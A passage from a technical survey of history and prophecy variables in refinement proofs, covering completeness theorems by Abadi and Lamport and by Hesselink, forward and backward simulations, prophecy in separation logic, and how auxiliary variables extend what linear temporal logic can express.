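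There is nevertheless no refinement mapping from C to A, even with history variables. Suppose C has just received 3 as its first input. If C processes it, *out* changes from 0 to 3 in a single step. A can make that change only if it already holds 3 as a waiting input, so the mapping must include the 3 in A's state now. But C may instead undo the 3, receive 5 and output 5. A cannot discard the 3, so its next output would have to be 3. The two runs of C are identical up to the arrival of the 3, so no record of the past can determine whether A's state should include it.

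The prophecy variable *p* is *do* if C's next output or undo step will be an output, and *undo* if it will be an undo. It can start with either value. An output step requires *p* = *do*, an undo step requires *p* = *undo*, and after either step *p* may again take either value. Input steps leave *p* unchanged. The refinement mapping sets A's *in* to *rdy* if *p* = *undo* and to C's *in* otherwise. It leaves *num*, *sum* and *out* unchanged. The table shows a run in which C undoes the input 3 and processes the input 5.

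| Event in C | *in* in C | *p* | *in* in A | *out* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *rdy* | undo | *rdy* | 0 |
| Input 3 | 3 | undo | *rdy* | 0 |
| Undo | *rdy* | do | *rdy* | 0 |
| Input 5 | 5 | do | 5 | 0 |
| Output | *rdy* | do or undo | *rdy* | 5 |

A never receives the 3, so C's first input and its undo both correspond to stuttering steps of A.

A single prediction is not enough if several inputs can wait at once. Lamport and Merz therefore also consider a machine that keeps its inputs in a queue, where *p* is a list with one prediction for each queued input. An input step appends a new prediction, and the output or undo step for that input removes it. The mapping keeps only the inputs that the machine will process. If the queue is ⟨3, 2, 1, 4, 7⟩ and *p* is ⟨do, undo, undo, do, undo⟩, the queue in the specification is ⟨3, 4⟩. If the machine can process its waiting inputs in any order,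 *p* is instead a function that assigns do or undo to each of them. Predictions can be stored in any other data structure, provided that an action that makes a prediction allows every possible value and an action that fulfils one removes or replaces it.

Abadi and Lamport also used prophecy variables to slow an implementation down when the specification takes more steps than it does. The general forms of their conditions, P2 and P4, let Sᵖ match one step of S with several steps, all but one of which change only the guess. Lamport and Merz use a separate stuttering variable for this. To add four stuttering steps after every step of some action, they use a counter that is normally 0. The action sets it to 4, and each stuttering step then lowers it by 1 while the rest of the machine waits. In the undo example, a stuttering variable can replace the prophecy variable. Adding a stuttering step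 just before each output and mapping that step to A's input step ensures that A receives an input only when C is certain to process it. Lamport and Merz point out that this works only because the example unrealistically hides the inputs. If an observer could see an input arrive, the mapping could not postpone it.

### When does a read take effect?

The need for prediction also arises in algorithms designed for practical use, such as the atomic snapshot algorithm of Afek and colleagues. In this algorithm, several writers each update their own register while readers take snapshots of all the registers. The specification requires linearizability, which means that every read and every write must take effect at a single instant between its beginning and its end. An observer can see when an operation begins and ends but not when it takes effect, so a refinement mapping has to specify that instant.

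Lamport and Merz study a simplified version of the algorithm. A writer stores each new value together with the number of times it has written, so that no two of its writes are identical. A reader reads the registers one at a time, in any order, and repeats this until two successive passes find the same contents, which it returns as the snapshot.

Suppose a reader has completed one pass and, early in its second pass, has again found the old value in the register of a writer *w*. Now *w* stores a new value and is about to finish its write. What happens next determines the order of the read and the write:

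- If no other writer acts, the second pass agrees with the first, and the reader returns the old value of *w*. The read must then take effect before the write by *w*.
- If another writer *u* changes its register before the reader reaches it, the two passes disagree. If there are no further writes, the reader makes two more passes and returns the new value of *w*. The read must then take effect after the write by *w*.

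When *w* finishes, its write must already have taken effect, so the mapping must have fixed by then whether the read came first. That order depends on whether *u* writes later.

Lamport and Merz divide the proof into two parts, only one of which needs prophecy. They introduce an intermediate specification that keeps, for each read in progress, a list of the snapshots it may return. The list begins with the contents of the memory when the read starts, and every later write appends the new contents. When the read ends, it returns one of the entries on the list. To prove that the algorithm implements this specification, they add a history variable that builds the same list.

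They then prove that the intermediate specification implements the original one. When a read begins, a prophecy variable guesses which position on the list will hold the snapshot that the read returns. In the scenario above, the right guess is 1 if *u* does not write and 3 if it does, since the writes by *w* and *u* add the second and third entries. The mapping lets the read take effect as soon as the predicted entry is on the list. A single write may add the entry that several reads will return, so a stuttering variable provides a separate step for each read.

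Lamport and Merz suggest the same approach for Herlihy and Wing's queue, another algorithm for which a refinement mapping has to predict the future. The intermediate specification records only a partial order in which items may leave the queue, and the prophecy variable predicts the actual order.

### Prophecies in a program logic

All of these proofs compare one state machine with another, but history variables were first used in proofs about program text. In *The Future is Ours*, Jung, Lepigre and colleagues (2020) found only two earlier attempts to use prophecy variables in such proofs. Vafeiadis had used them informally in his doctoral thesis, in a proof that turned out to be flawed. Zhang and colleagues had allowed predictions only about steps in the same block of code, so a prediction made in one thread could not be about another thread's steps.

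Jung and colleagues explain their approach with a coin that a program creates and later reads. An eager coin is flipped to true or false when the program creates it. A lazy coin is flipped at the first read, and it stores the result and returns it every time. The two kinds behave the same for any program that uses them, so both should satisfy the same specification: when the program creates a coin, there is a Boolean *b* such that every read returns *b*. For the lazy coin, the proof has to name *b* before the coin is flipped.

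The solution uses two ghost operations. Creating a prophecy variable *p* yields an assertion Proph(*p*, *v*) for some value *v*, which means that if the program ever resolves *p*, the value will be *v*. Resolving *p* to a value *w* uses up the assertion and establishes that *v* = *w*. For the lazy coin, one creates *p* together with the coin and takes *b* to be the predicted value. The first read chooses a Boolean *r*, stores it and resolves *p* to *r*. This establishes that *r* = *b*, and later reads return the stored value.

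These rules would be unsound if two threads could resolve the same *p*. One thread might resolve it to true and the other to false. Then *v* would equal both, a contradiction from which one could prove anything. Jung and colleagues prevent this with separation logic, in which an assertion can represent ownership of a resource such as a memory cell. Proph(*p*, *v*) represents the exclusive right to resolve *p*. A proof cannot duplicate this right, so at most one thread has it, and no thread has it after the resolution.

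For a program that makes repeated choices, *p* can predict a whole sequence of values, and each resolution removes the first of them. A program can also resolve *p* in the same indivisible step as another operation. Jung and colleagues need this when several threads race to update a shared location and the proof depends on identifying the winner in advance. With these tools, they verified Herlihy and Wing's queue and RDCSS, the data structure in Vafeiadis's flawed proof. RDCSS checks two memory locations and updates one of them if both hold the expected values. Jung and colleagues also added prophecy variables to the program verifier VeriFast, and their examples there include a different snapshot algorithm, Jayanti's.

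Jung and colleagues prove the rules sound by considering any finite execution of the program. The execution already contains every resolution, so they can read the values from it and supply them to the proof from the start. They need no counterpart to P6 because they prove only safety properties, for which finite executions are enough.

A separate theorem justifies erasing the ghost operations. If a complete program with prophecy operations never gets stuck and its result satisfies a given condition, the same is true of the program without them. The theorem does not cover proofs about only part of a program, because the statement {P} S {Q} may contain Proph(*p*, *v*), which has no meaning once the resolutions are erased.

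### Witnesses in invariant proofs

*Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) uses prophecy to simplify the invariants in safety proofs. Such an invariant often has to combine "there is" with "for every", which makes it harder for a computer to find and check. A prophecy witness names the object that "there is" introduces, so the remaining formulas can refer to it directly.

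In one of their examples, each of several teams has a dealer, who starts with one token for every team. At least one team is inactive, and whether a team is active never changes. At each step, the dealer of some active team may lose a token. The aim is to prove that the system never reaches a state in which every dealer has lost at least one token. The natural invariant is that some inactive team's dealer holds a token for every team.

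With prophecy, one instead adds a constant *w* and assumes team *w* is inactive. The proof then works backwards from a supposed bad state, in which the dealer of *w* must lack some token. Dealers of inactive teams never lose tokens, so if this dealer lacks a token after a step, it also lacked that token before. The dealer would therefore have lacked a token at the start, which is a contradiction because all dealers start with all their tokens. No formula in this proof needs more than one quantifier.

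Adding *w* is sound if every trace from an initial state to a bad state has some fixed value of *w* that satisfies the assumption throughout. That value may depend on the entire trace, although in this example one can choose it from the initial state alone. Frenkel and colleagues show that checking whether a witness is sound is itself a safety problem, so the same proof methods apply. They tested the approach on Raft and several variants of Paxos, protocols that let a group of computers agree on a value. In some cases it replaced a proof that alternated between "there is" and "for every" with one whose formulas use only "for every".

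## When history and prophecy variables are enough for a proof

In every example so far, adding an auxiliary variable made a refinement mapping possible. Abadi and Lamport proved that this always works if the two specifications satisfy three hypotheses. Their completeness theorem is as follows.

Suppose S₁ implements S₂, S₁ is machine closed, and S₂ is internally continuous and has finite invisible nondeterminism. Then one can add a history variable to S₁ to obtain S₁ʰ, and a prophecy variable to S₁ʰ to obtain S₁ʰᵖ, so that a refinement mapping exists from S₁ʰᵖ to S₂.

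The history variable satisfies H1 to H5. The prophecy variable satisfies P1 to P6 in their general form, which also lets it insert stuttering steps. The three hypotheses are sufficient but not necessary. For example, any specification implements itself, and the identity function proves this even if the specification violates all three.

### Machine closure

A specification is machine closed if every finite run of its state machine is the beginning of some trace the specification allows. The supplementary property then doesn't rule out any finite run, so the state machine alone determines which moves are possible.

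To see why S₁ must be machine closed, suppose that S₂ is a clock whose state machine advances the display by one hour at a time. The state machine of S₁ can move the display from any hour to any other, but its supplementary property requires the display to advance in the same way as in S₂. The two specifications allow the same visible traces, but only the machine of S₁ can step from 3 to 7. A refinement mapping leaves the display unchanged, so by R3 the machine of S₂ would also have to take that step. Auxiliary variables do not help, because the extended machine must still be able to match every step of the original one.

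Hesselink (2005), in *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications*, gives an example in which the violation is less obvious. A variable *k* starts at 0. From 0 it may change to any positive number, and from any other number it decreases by 2. The supplementary property requires *k* to equal 0 infinitely often. If *k* changes from 0 to 3, it continues through 1, −1, −3 and so on and never returns to 0. The step rules therefore permit a change from 0 to an odd number, but no trace that satisfies the supplementary property contains one. Hesselink encourages people to write such specifications when they are clearer than the machine-closed alternative, which here would allow *k* to change from 0 only to positive even numbers.

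### The counter with no upper bound

S₂ has finite invisible nondeterminism if, for every visible trace it allows and every number *n*, only finitely many hidden histories fit the first *n* visible states. Histories that differ only in stuttering count as one.

A counter without an upper bound, here in Lamport and Merz's version, shows why this hypothesis is needed. In S₁, a visible number *x* starts at 0 and rises by 1 at each step, and the supplementary property requires it to stop eventually. S₂ has no supplementary property but has a hidden number *y*, which may start at any natural number. Each step raises *x* by 1 and lowers *y* by 1, and no step is possible once *y* is 0. Both specifications allow exactly the visible traces in which *x* counts up to some number and stops.

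A refinement mapping from S₁ to S₂ must give *y* a value in the first state that is at least the number of steps remaining. By P6, only finitely many guesses can accompany that state, so the mapping can produce only finitely many starting values of *y*. If B is the largest of them, S₁ also allows *x* to count to B + 1, and the mapping has no starting value of *y* large enough for that trace. Adding a history variable does not help, because by H4 it never limits how far the machine can still count.

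In this example, S₂ violates the finiteness condition, as Abadi and Lamport say of their own version. Lamport and Merz write that S₁ violates it, but S₁ has no hidden variables.

The example also shows how a hidden infinite choice can make a state machine impose a liveness requirement. S₂ consists only of a state machine, and its complete traces form a safety property. But an observer who sees only *x* finds that it always stops, which is a liveness requirement because no finite stretch of counting could violate it. Abadi and Lamport prove that a state machine with finite invisible nondeterminism always generates a visible safety property. They also prove the converse, that every visible safety property has a machine of this kind that generates it. The machine they construct stores everything the observer has seen in its hidden variable, so each visible history has only one hidden history.

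### The hidden bit

The third hypothesis is that S₂ is internally continuous. This means that S₂ allows a complete trace whenever it allows the trace's visible part and every finite beginning of the trace also begins some trace that S₂ allows.

Suppose S₁ is a counter that may stop at any number or continue forever, with no hidden variables and no supplementary property. S₂ has the same counter and a hidden bit *b*, which is set at the start and never changes. Its supplementary property requires *b* to be true if the counter stops and false otherwise. The visible traces are again the same, S₂ is machine closed, and there are only two hidden histories for each visible one. But S₂ is not internally continuous, because it forbids the trace in which *b* is true and the counter never stops, even though every finite beginning of that trace is acceptable and so is its visible part.

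Adding a prophecy variable *p* to S₁ that guesses whether the counter will stop is not enough for a proof. If the guess is "yes", the extended machine must still let the counter take any finite number of steps, because the counter may stop arbitrarily late, so no single step shows that the guess was wrong. The supplementary property cannot exclude the wrong guess either, because P5 requires it to ignore *p*. The extended specification therefore allows a trace in which the guess is "yes" and the counter never stops, and the mapping would turn this trace into one that S₂ forbids. Abadi and Lamport show that every other prophecy variable fails too, even with a history variable added. Each state has only finitely many guesses, so the guesses that work for later and later stopping points can be combined into guesses for a run that never stops.

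A designer can make any specification internally continuous, without changing its visible traces, by weakening the supplementary property to allow the missing complete traces. In the example, *b* could then have either value in any trace, so it would no longer mean anything. Specifications whose complete traces form a safety property are always internally continuous.

When S₂ is not internally continuous, one can still use refinement mappings to prove that S₁ satisfies the safety requirements of S₂, provided that S₁ is machine closed and the state machine of S₂ has finite invisible nondeterminism. Abadi and Lamport wrote that they did not know whether anything similar held for arbitrary liveness requirements.

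### How the proof works

The history variable *h* stores the entire run of S₁ so far, and each step appends the new state to it. S₁ʰ contains only values of *h* that begin an allowed trace of S₁. H4 requires S₁ʰ to match every step of S₁, so the run with the new state appended must also begin an allowed trace. Machine closure guarantees that it does.

The prophecy variable *p* stores a finite run that begins an allowed trace of S₂ and looks the same to an observer as *h*. The refinement mapping maps each state to the last state in *p*. In the ten-digit example, once the implementation has displayed a 7, *p* can contain any of the 10⁹ lists of ten digits that begin with 7.

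To verify P4, suppose that a step extends *h* to *h*′ and that *p*′ matches *h*′. The longest prefix of *p*′ that matches *h* is then a suitable guess before the step. If *p*′ is several states longer than this prefix, the extended machine adds those states one at a time while S₁ stutters. P6 requires every *h* to have at least one matching *p*, which holds because S₁ implements S₂, and only finitely many, which holds because S₂ has finite invisible nondeterminism. By König's lemma, the finite matches can be joined into an infinite sequence of guesses for each trace of S₁, so adding *p* leaves the visible traces unchanged.

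The mapping satisfies R1 because *p* and *h* look the same to an observer, and R2 because *p* starts with an initial state of S₂. It satisfies R3 because *p* either stays the same or grows by one step of S₂. For R4, applying the mapping to each state in any trace of S₁ʰᵖ gives a sequence whose every finite beginning also begins an allowed trace of S₂. The sequence's visible part is allowed because S₁ implements S₂. By internal continuity, S₂ therefore allows the whole sequence.

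### Forward and backward simulations

A simulation proof can avoid adding variables by relating each state of the implementation to several states of the specification. *Forward and Backward Simulations* (Lynch and Vaandrager, 1995) studies this method for automata whose steps are labeled with visible or internal actions. A trace here is the sequence of visible actions in an execution, and it may be finite. The automata have no supplementary property.

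Let A be the implementation and B the specification. A forward simulation is a relation between their states with two properties:

- Every start state of A is related to at least one start state of B.
- If A can step from *s* to *s*′ and *u* is related to *s*, then B can move from *u* to some state *u*′ related to *s*′, with the same visible actions.

A backward simulation must relate every state of A to at least one state of B, and it reverses the direction of the match:

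- Every state of B that is related to a start state of A is itself a start state.
- If A can step from *s* to *s*′ and *u*′ is related to *s*′, then B can move to *u*′ from some state *u* related to *s*, with the same visible actions.

B may take several steps to match one step of A, or none if the step is internal. If there is a forward simulation from A to B, every trace of A is a trace of B, because one can start from a related start state of B and match the execution of A step by step. A backward simulation guarantees this only for finite traces, because the matching starts at the last state. For infinite traces, Lynch and Vaandrager also require that each state of A be related to only finitely many states of B.

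They use two automata to show that this requirement is necessary. Automaton A performs the action *a* forever. Automaton B can start at any natural number and counts down by 1 with each *a* until it reaches 0. Relating every state of A to every number gives a backward simulation, since B can always reach *u* from *u* + 1. Both automata can perform any finite number of *a*'s, but only A can perform infinitely many.

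The ten-digit example has no forward simulation from the implementation to the specification. Such a simulation would have to relate the implementation's start state to a particular list of ten digits, and the implementation could then display a different first digit. A backward simulation works if the implementation stores the digits it has displayed. The simulation relates each of the implementation's states to every list that begins with the digits stored there. The list never has to change between the end of a run and its start, and the specification can start with any list. If the implementation stores only its latest digit, the same approach fails, because a list that agrees with that digit may disagree with the digit before it.

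In their completeness theorem, Lynch and Vaandrager show that if every finite trace of A is a trace of B, then there is an intermediate automaton C with a forward simulation from A to C and a backward simulation from C to B. The states of C can be the finite traces of A, so that C records every visible action. If B has finite invisible nondeterminism, the backward simulation relates each state of C to finitely many states of B, and the method also covers infinite traces. Lynch and Vaandrager also give a pair of automata for which, under this finiteness requirement, a forward simulation followed by a backward one works but the reverse order does not.

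Forward simulation alone is enough if B is deterministic, meaning that it has one start state and the visible actions so far determine its current state. The proof relates each state *s* of A to the states that B can reach by the visible actions of some run of A that ends in *s*. This requires no guessing because B has no hidden choices. In the averaging example, the machine that stores all its inputs is deterministic as long as the inputs are visible, so a history variable was enough. Lamport and Merz hid the inputs to construct their undo example, which made the specification nondeterministic, so this theorem no longer applied.

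A forward simulation from A to B exists exactly when one can add a history variable to A and then find a refinement mapping to B. Backward simulations correspond to prophecy variables in the same way. According to Hesselink, a 1986 paper had already proved that forward and backward simulations together are complete for terminating programs. He notes that this paper and the one by Abadi and Lamport do not cite each other and share no references.

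### Eternity variables and prophecy constants

The finiteness condition can be a burden in practice. Hesselink gives the example of a prophecy that guesses the sequence number of a database transaction. Allowing only finitely many guesses would limit how many transactions the specification allows, but a designer would normally want the database to be able to run forever.

Simply removing the condition would make the method unsound, for the same reason as in the countdown example above. Hesselink calls such an added countdown a "doomsday prophet", because its starting value predicts when the run must end.

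Hesselink's alternative is an eternity variable *m*, whose value is chosen before the run begins and never changes. A relation R specifies which values of *m* are acceptable in each state, and the extended specification discards every trace in which *m* is unacceptable in any state. The designer must prove that for each trace of the original specification, some value of *m* is acceptable in all its states. Adding *m* then preserves every trace, because one can choose its value based on the entire trace. The proof doesn't have to construct that value from finite prefixes of the trace, so it needs neither König's lemma nor a limit on the number of values.

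Lamport and Merz get essentially the same thing from ordinary logic and call it a prophecy constant. For the unbounded counter, they observe that in every trace of S₁, *x* never exceeds some natural number *n*. So it is enough to prove, separately for each *n*, that S₁ with the added requirement *x* ≤ *n* implements S₂. The mapping for that *n* sets *y* to *n* − *x*. When *x* rises by 1, *y* falls by 1, and *y* was positive before the step because *x* was below *n*. *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* (Merz, 2017) describes this as replacing one refinement mapping with many, one for each value of a parameter.

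We can handle the hidden bit by dividing the traces of S₁ into two cases. The mapping sets *b* to true if the counter eventually stops and to false otherwise. The constant that distinguishes the cases can depend on the whole infinite trace, which P5 prevented an ordinary prophecy variable from doing.

A constant can also replace repeated predictions. In a larger example by Hesselink, a counter climbs from 0 and jumps back to 0 infinitely often. At the start of each climb, the specification must predict the height from which the counter will jump. The heights have no upper limit, so a prophecy variable that guesses the next one violates the finiteness condition. Instead, *m* is an infinite list of all the heights from which the counter will jump. A history variable records the heights reached so far, and R requires the list to agree with this record. A suitable list exists for every trace,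 because recorded entries never change and the record eventually fills every position. After *n* jumps, the mapping reads the next prediction from position *n* of the list, counting from 0.

Hesselink's completeness theorem replaces internal continuity with a weaker condition, the preservation of quiescence, and needs neither machine closure nor finite invisible nondeterminism. Quiescence is preserved if, whenever S₁ may repeat its current state forever, the matching trace of S₂ may do so too. Hesselink reports that an earlier version of the theorem, from 2002, was wrong because it omitted this condition. The hidden bit still violates the condition, because a counter that runs forever in S₁ could have stopped at any point, but the matching trace of S₂ has *b* false and is not allowed to stop. Lamport and Merz avoid the condition by adding a variable that changes forever, so that the implementation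 never repeats its complete state indefinitely.

### Naming the entire trace in advance

With prophecy constants, the completeness proof becomes very short. Suppose that S₁ implements S₂, and set aside differences in the number of stuttering steps for the moment. Lamport and Merz proceed as follows:

1. Add to S₁ a history variable *h* that starts at 1 and rises by 1 at every step, so that it gives the current position in the trace.
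2. Add a constant σ whose value is an entire trace of S₁, and require the current state always to equal σ[*h*], the state at position *h* of σ. This excludes no trace of S₁, because each trace satisfies the requirement when σ is that trace itself.
3. For each σ, choose a complete trace *f*(σ) of S₂ that looks the same to an observer. There must be one because S₁ implements S₂.
4. Map the current state to *f*(σ)[*h*], the state at the same position of the chosen trace.

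As *h* rises, the mapping goes through *f*(σ) from beginning to end. The result is an allowed trace of S₂ because *f*(σ) is one. The table shows the construction for the unbounded counter, with one run that stops at 2 and another that stops at 3. The S₂ columns give the pair (*x*, *y*).

| *h* | *x* in S₁, stopping at 2 | State of S₂ | *x* in S₁, stopping at 3 | State of S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
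| 1 | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 | (0, 3) |
| 2 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 2) |
| 3 | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 1) |
| 4 | 2 | (2, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) |
| 5 | 2 | (2, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) |

The two runs of S₁ are identical for the first three values of *h*, so the mapping can determine which value of *y* to use only from σ. If S₂ needs more steps than S₁ between two visible changes, a stuttering variable adds stuttering steps to S₁ so that the positions in the two runs match.

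This proof predicts the execution of the implementation. Merz contrasts it with proofs like Abadi and Lamport's, which predict the execution of the specification. The latter approach requires reasoning only about finite beginnings of traces, but it also requires internal continuity.

### What completeness does not provide

These theorems guarantee that a mapping exists if the implementation is correct, but they do not help anyone find it. Choosing *f*(σ) for every σ in the third step above requires already knowing that S₁ implements S₂. Lamport and Merz write that their own proof puts a "state-based veneer over a behavioral proof". Refinement mappings were meant to replace arguments about infinite traces with arguments about single states and steps. Here the whole trace has become part of the state, which makes the states far too complex for an automatic checker to handle.

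Abadi and Lamport had encountered the same circularity. They could have removed both hypotheses about S₂ by replacing P6 with the requirement that adding *p* leave the visible traces unchanged. But verifying that requirement would involve proving that one specification implements another, which was the original problem. They concluded that the stronger theorem would have little practical value.

Hesselink is more optimistic about using eternity variables in practice. In his applications, the constant is an infinite list that a history variable gradually fills in, as in the example of the jumping counter. Showing that a suitable constant exists for every trace is then trivial, and the rest of the proof concerns only states and steps. He used this method to verify a database interface and checked the proof with the theorem prover NQTHM. But he acknowledges that restricting the method to constants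 of this kind makes it incomplete. Lamport and Merz object that practical proofs almost always require repeated predictions, and that a constant must encode all of them at once. They prefer prophecy variables that make each prediction when it is needed.

The theorems also do not establish whether a given language can express the variables and the mapping. Abadi and Lamport treat specifications as mathematical objects and do not discuss how to write them, while Lamport and Merz assume a sufficiently expressive language such as TLA+. Merz points out that prophecy variables are for use in proofs, and that a specification extended with one need not be implementable.

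Finally, the theorems concern only which traces are possible. In an example by Hesselink, two systems each end by displaying 0 or 1. One chooses the number in its first step and keeps it hidden, while the other chooses it in its last step. Each implements the other because they have the same visible traces. Probabilities make no difference either. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100 can produce the same sequences of heads and tails, so each implements the other.

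## What the added variables let a temporal formula say

History and prophecy variables can also serve as labels in a requirement. The designer of the control system wanted to require that a fault precede every alarm and that the server eventually answer every request. The most widely used language for such requirements is linear temporal logic, or LTL. According to Markey (2004), Pnueli introduced temporal logics in 1977 as a tool for reasoning about concurrent programs.

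An LTL formula is true or false at each step of a trace. The simplest formulas are atomic propositions such as "alarm", which is true at the steps that carry that label. One can combine formulas with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with four temporal operators:

- X *a* ("next *a*") is true at step *t* if *a* is true at step *t* + 1.
- *a* U *b* ("*a* until *b*") is true at step *t* if *b* is true at *t* or some later step, and *a* is true at every step from *t* until just before then.
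- F *a* ("eventually *a*") is true at step *t* if *a* is true at *t* or some later step.
- G *a* ("always *a*") is true at step *t* if *a* is true at *t* and every later step.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. For example, G (request → F served) requires that the server eventually answer every request.

Past operators look back from the current step in the same way. In the notation of Lidell and Piterman (2026), in *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA*, they are:

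- Y *a* ("previously *a*") is true at step *t* if *t* > 0 and *a* is true at step *t* − 1.
- *a* S *b* ("*a* since *b*") is true at step *t* if *b* is true at *t* or some earlier step, and *a* is true at every step after that, up to and including *t*.
- O *a* ("once *a*") is true at step *t* if *a* is true at *t* or some earlier step.
- H *a* ("historically *a*") is true at step *t* if *a* is true at *t* and every earlier step.

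### Three ways to require a fault before every alarm

With a past operator, the requirement is G (alarm → O fault). *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past* (Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, 2002) uses the same formula, with "problem" instead of "fault", to show how naturally past operators express such conditions.

With a Boolean history variable *h* that turns true at the first fault and stays true, the requirement becomes G (alarm → *h*). The formula no longer needs a past operator because *h* always has the same value as O fault.

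With only future operators, one can write (¬alarm U fault) ∨ G ¬alarm, which holds when either no alarm rings before the first fault or no alarm ever rings. All three versions allow an alarm at the same step as the first fault.

Suppose the alarm also has a reset button, and faults from before a reset should no longer count. Laroussinie and colleagues point out that G (reset → G (alarm → O fault)) does not express this, because O still counts faults from before the reset. They study an additional operator N, "from now on", which discards everything before the current step, and write G (reset → N G (alarm → O fault)). With a history variable, only the update rule has to change, so that at a reset *h* becomes false unless there is a fault at that step.

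### Shorter formulas, but no new requirements

The alarm example is typical in that its requirement can also be written without past operators. According to *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a 1980 paper by Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi established that past operators do not let LTL express any more requirements. Gabbay later proved a separation theorem, which states that any formula can be rewritten as a combination of formulas that each concern only the past or only the future. Step 0 has no earlier steps, so the formulas about the past reduce there to conditions on step 0 itself, which need no past operators.

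For a requirement on whole traces, the rewritten formula has to agree with the original only at step 0. Laroussinie and colleagues illustrate this with *a* U *b* and F (*b* ∧ H (*a* ∨ *b*)). Both are true at step 0 if *b* eventually holds and *a* holds at every step before the first *b*. They can differ at step 5, because H also covers steps 0 to 4.

But removing past operators can make a formula much longer. Laroussinie and colleagues prove this with *n* + 1 atomic propositions, *p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, and the requirement that any step matching step 0 on *p*₁ to *p*ₙ also match it on *p*₀. With past operators, a formula for this requirement can identify step 0 as the only step with no previous one, and its length grows in proportion to *n*.

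Now let φ be any future-only formula for the same requirement. Since φ cannot look back, G φ applies the requirement to the trace from each step onwards, treating that step as step 0. Any two steps that agree on *p*₁ to *p*ₙ must then agree on *p*₀. A finite automaton that checks this must record which of the 2ⁿ combinations of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ have occurred, and with which value of *p*₀, so its number of states must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Since every LTL formula has an automaton whose number of states is at most exponential in the formula's length, the length of φ must grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ.

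History variables avoid this growth without past operators. In the example, *n* + 1 bits can store the values of *p*₀ to *p*ₙ at step 0 and never change afterwards. The formula then compares the current values with the stored ones, and its length is again proportional to *n*. *Automated Reasoning in Temporal DL-Lite* (2020) uses new propositions in a similar way to remove past operators from any formula. The result is only linearly longer and is satisfiable exactly when the original is. Because of the exponential gap, a translation this short needs the new propositions.

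The shorter formulas are not necessarily harder to check. Deciding whether a finite-state system satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete with or without past operators, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Adding N can make formulas exponentially shorter again, but Laroussinie and colleagues show that the problem then becomes EXPSPACE-complete and can require exponential memory.

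### A bit that flips at every step

A hidden variable can also let a formula express a requirement that LTL alone cannot express at any length. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, gives the example of requiring *p* to hold at every even step while allowing it to be true or false at odd steps.

Two plausible formulas for "*p* holds at every even step", counting from step 0, are too strict. The formula *p* ∧ G (*p* → X ¬*p*) ∧ G (¬*p* → X *p*) makes *p* alternate, which excludes the trace in which *p* always holds. The formula *p* ∧ G (*p* → X X *p*) requires *p* to hold at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on if it holds at step 1.

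To prove that every other attempt also fails, Wolper considers traces in which *p* is false at exactly one step *i*. Such a trace meets the requirement if and only if *i* is odd. Wolper shows that a formula with *n* next operators has the same truth value on all such traces with *i* > *n*, so it cannot distinguish odd *i* from even *i*.

The proof is by induction on the length of the formula. Removing the first state of the trace for *i* leaves the trace for *i* − 1, so X *f* is true on the trace for *i* exactly if *f* is true on the trace for *i* − 1. *f* has one fewer next operator than X *f*, so its value there does not depend on *i*. G *f* is true if *f* is true on the traces for *i*, *i* − 1, …, 0 and on the trace in which *p* always holds. By the induction hypothesis, *f* has the same value on the traces from *i* down to *n* + 1, and the remaining traces are the same for every *i*.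 The argument for U is similar. Past operators would not help, because any formula that uses them is equivalent at step 0 to one that does not.

With a hidden bit *q*, the requirement is easy to write:

There is a *q* such that *q* ∧ G (*q* → X ¬*q*) ∧ G (¬*q* → X *q*) ∧ G (*q* → *p*).

The first three conditions make *q* true at step 0 and flip it at every step, so it is true exactly at the even steps. The last condition requires *p* to hold whenever *q* does. Each value of *q* depends only on the previous one, so *q* records the past. *q* provides more than *h* did in the alarm example because no LTL formula, even with past operators, is true at exactly the even steps of every trace.

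"There is a *q*" works like hiding an internal variable in a specification, in that a visible trace is acceptable if some values of *q* complete it. Logicians have studied LTL with such quantifiers as a logic of its own, and *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) uses it to cover requirements such as "*b* eventually holds at an odd position". But no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time needed to decide whether a formula of this logic can be satisfied. Wolper therefore proposes adding operators that each describe a repeating pattern, such as "*p*, then anything, then *p*, then anything". These operators are enough for his example and many others, and deciding satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete.

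Wolper's requirement depends on step numbers, so it is not invariant under stuttering. A trace in which *p* is false only at step 1 meets the requirement, but repeating the trace's first state moves the false value to step 2, which violates it. Under Lamport's definitions, the requirement is therefore not a property. *On Relaxing Metric Information in Linear Temporal Logic* (2009) gives the general result that a requirement expressible in LTL is invariant under stuttering if and only if some LTL formula without the next operator expresses it.

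Counting something other than steps avoids the problem. Suppose a clock signal switches on and off, and *p* must hold every second time it switches on. Inserting repeated states does not change how many times the clock switches on, so the requirement is invariant under stuttering. A variation of Wolper's argument shows that LTL still cannot express it, but adding a hidden bit that flips whenever the clock switches on makes it expressible. This bit is an ordinary history variable even by Lamport and Merz's recipe, because it stays the same at stuttering steps.

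### A prophecy variable for each future operator

A label that has the value of F *p*, such as "the server will answer", depends on later steps, but it obeys a rule that relates neighbouring steps. If *x* stands for F *p*, then *x* is true now exactly if *p* is true now or *x* is true at the next step. Similarly, the history variable *h* that stands for O *p* is true now exactly if *p* is true now or *h* was true at the previous step. The table shows *x* and *h* for a trace in which *p* holds only at step 2. The last column contains other values of *x* that also obey the rule for *x*.

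| Step | *p* | *h*: *p* has held | *x*: *p* will hold | Other values for *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | true | true |
| 1 | false | false | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | true | true |
| 3 | false | true | false | true |
| 4 | false | true | false | true |
| 5 onwards | false | true | false | true |

The rule determines *h* completely, because *h* equals *p* at step 0, where there is no earlier step. An infinite trace has no last step from which to determine *x*. After the last step at which *p* holds, the rule only requires *x* to equal its own next value, so *x* can be false forever or true forever. If *p* never holds, *x* can be true at every step, and no finite part of the trace shows that this is wrong, because each value is consistent with the next.

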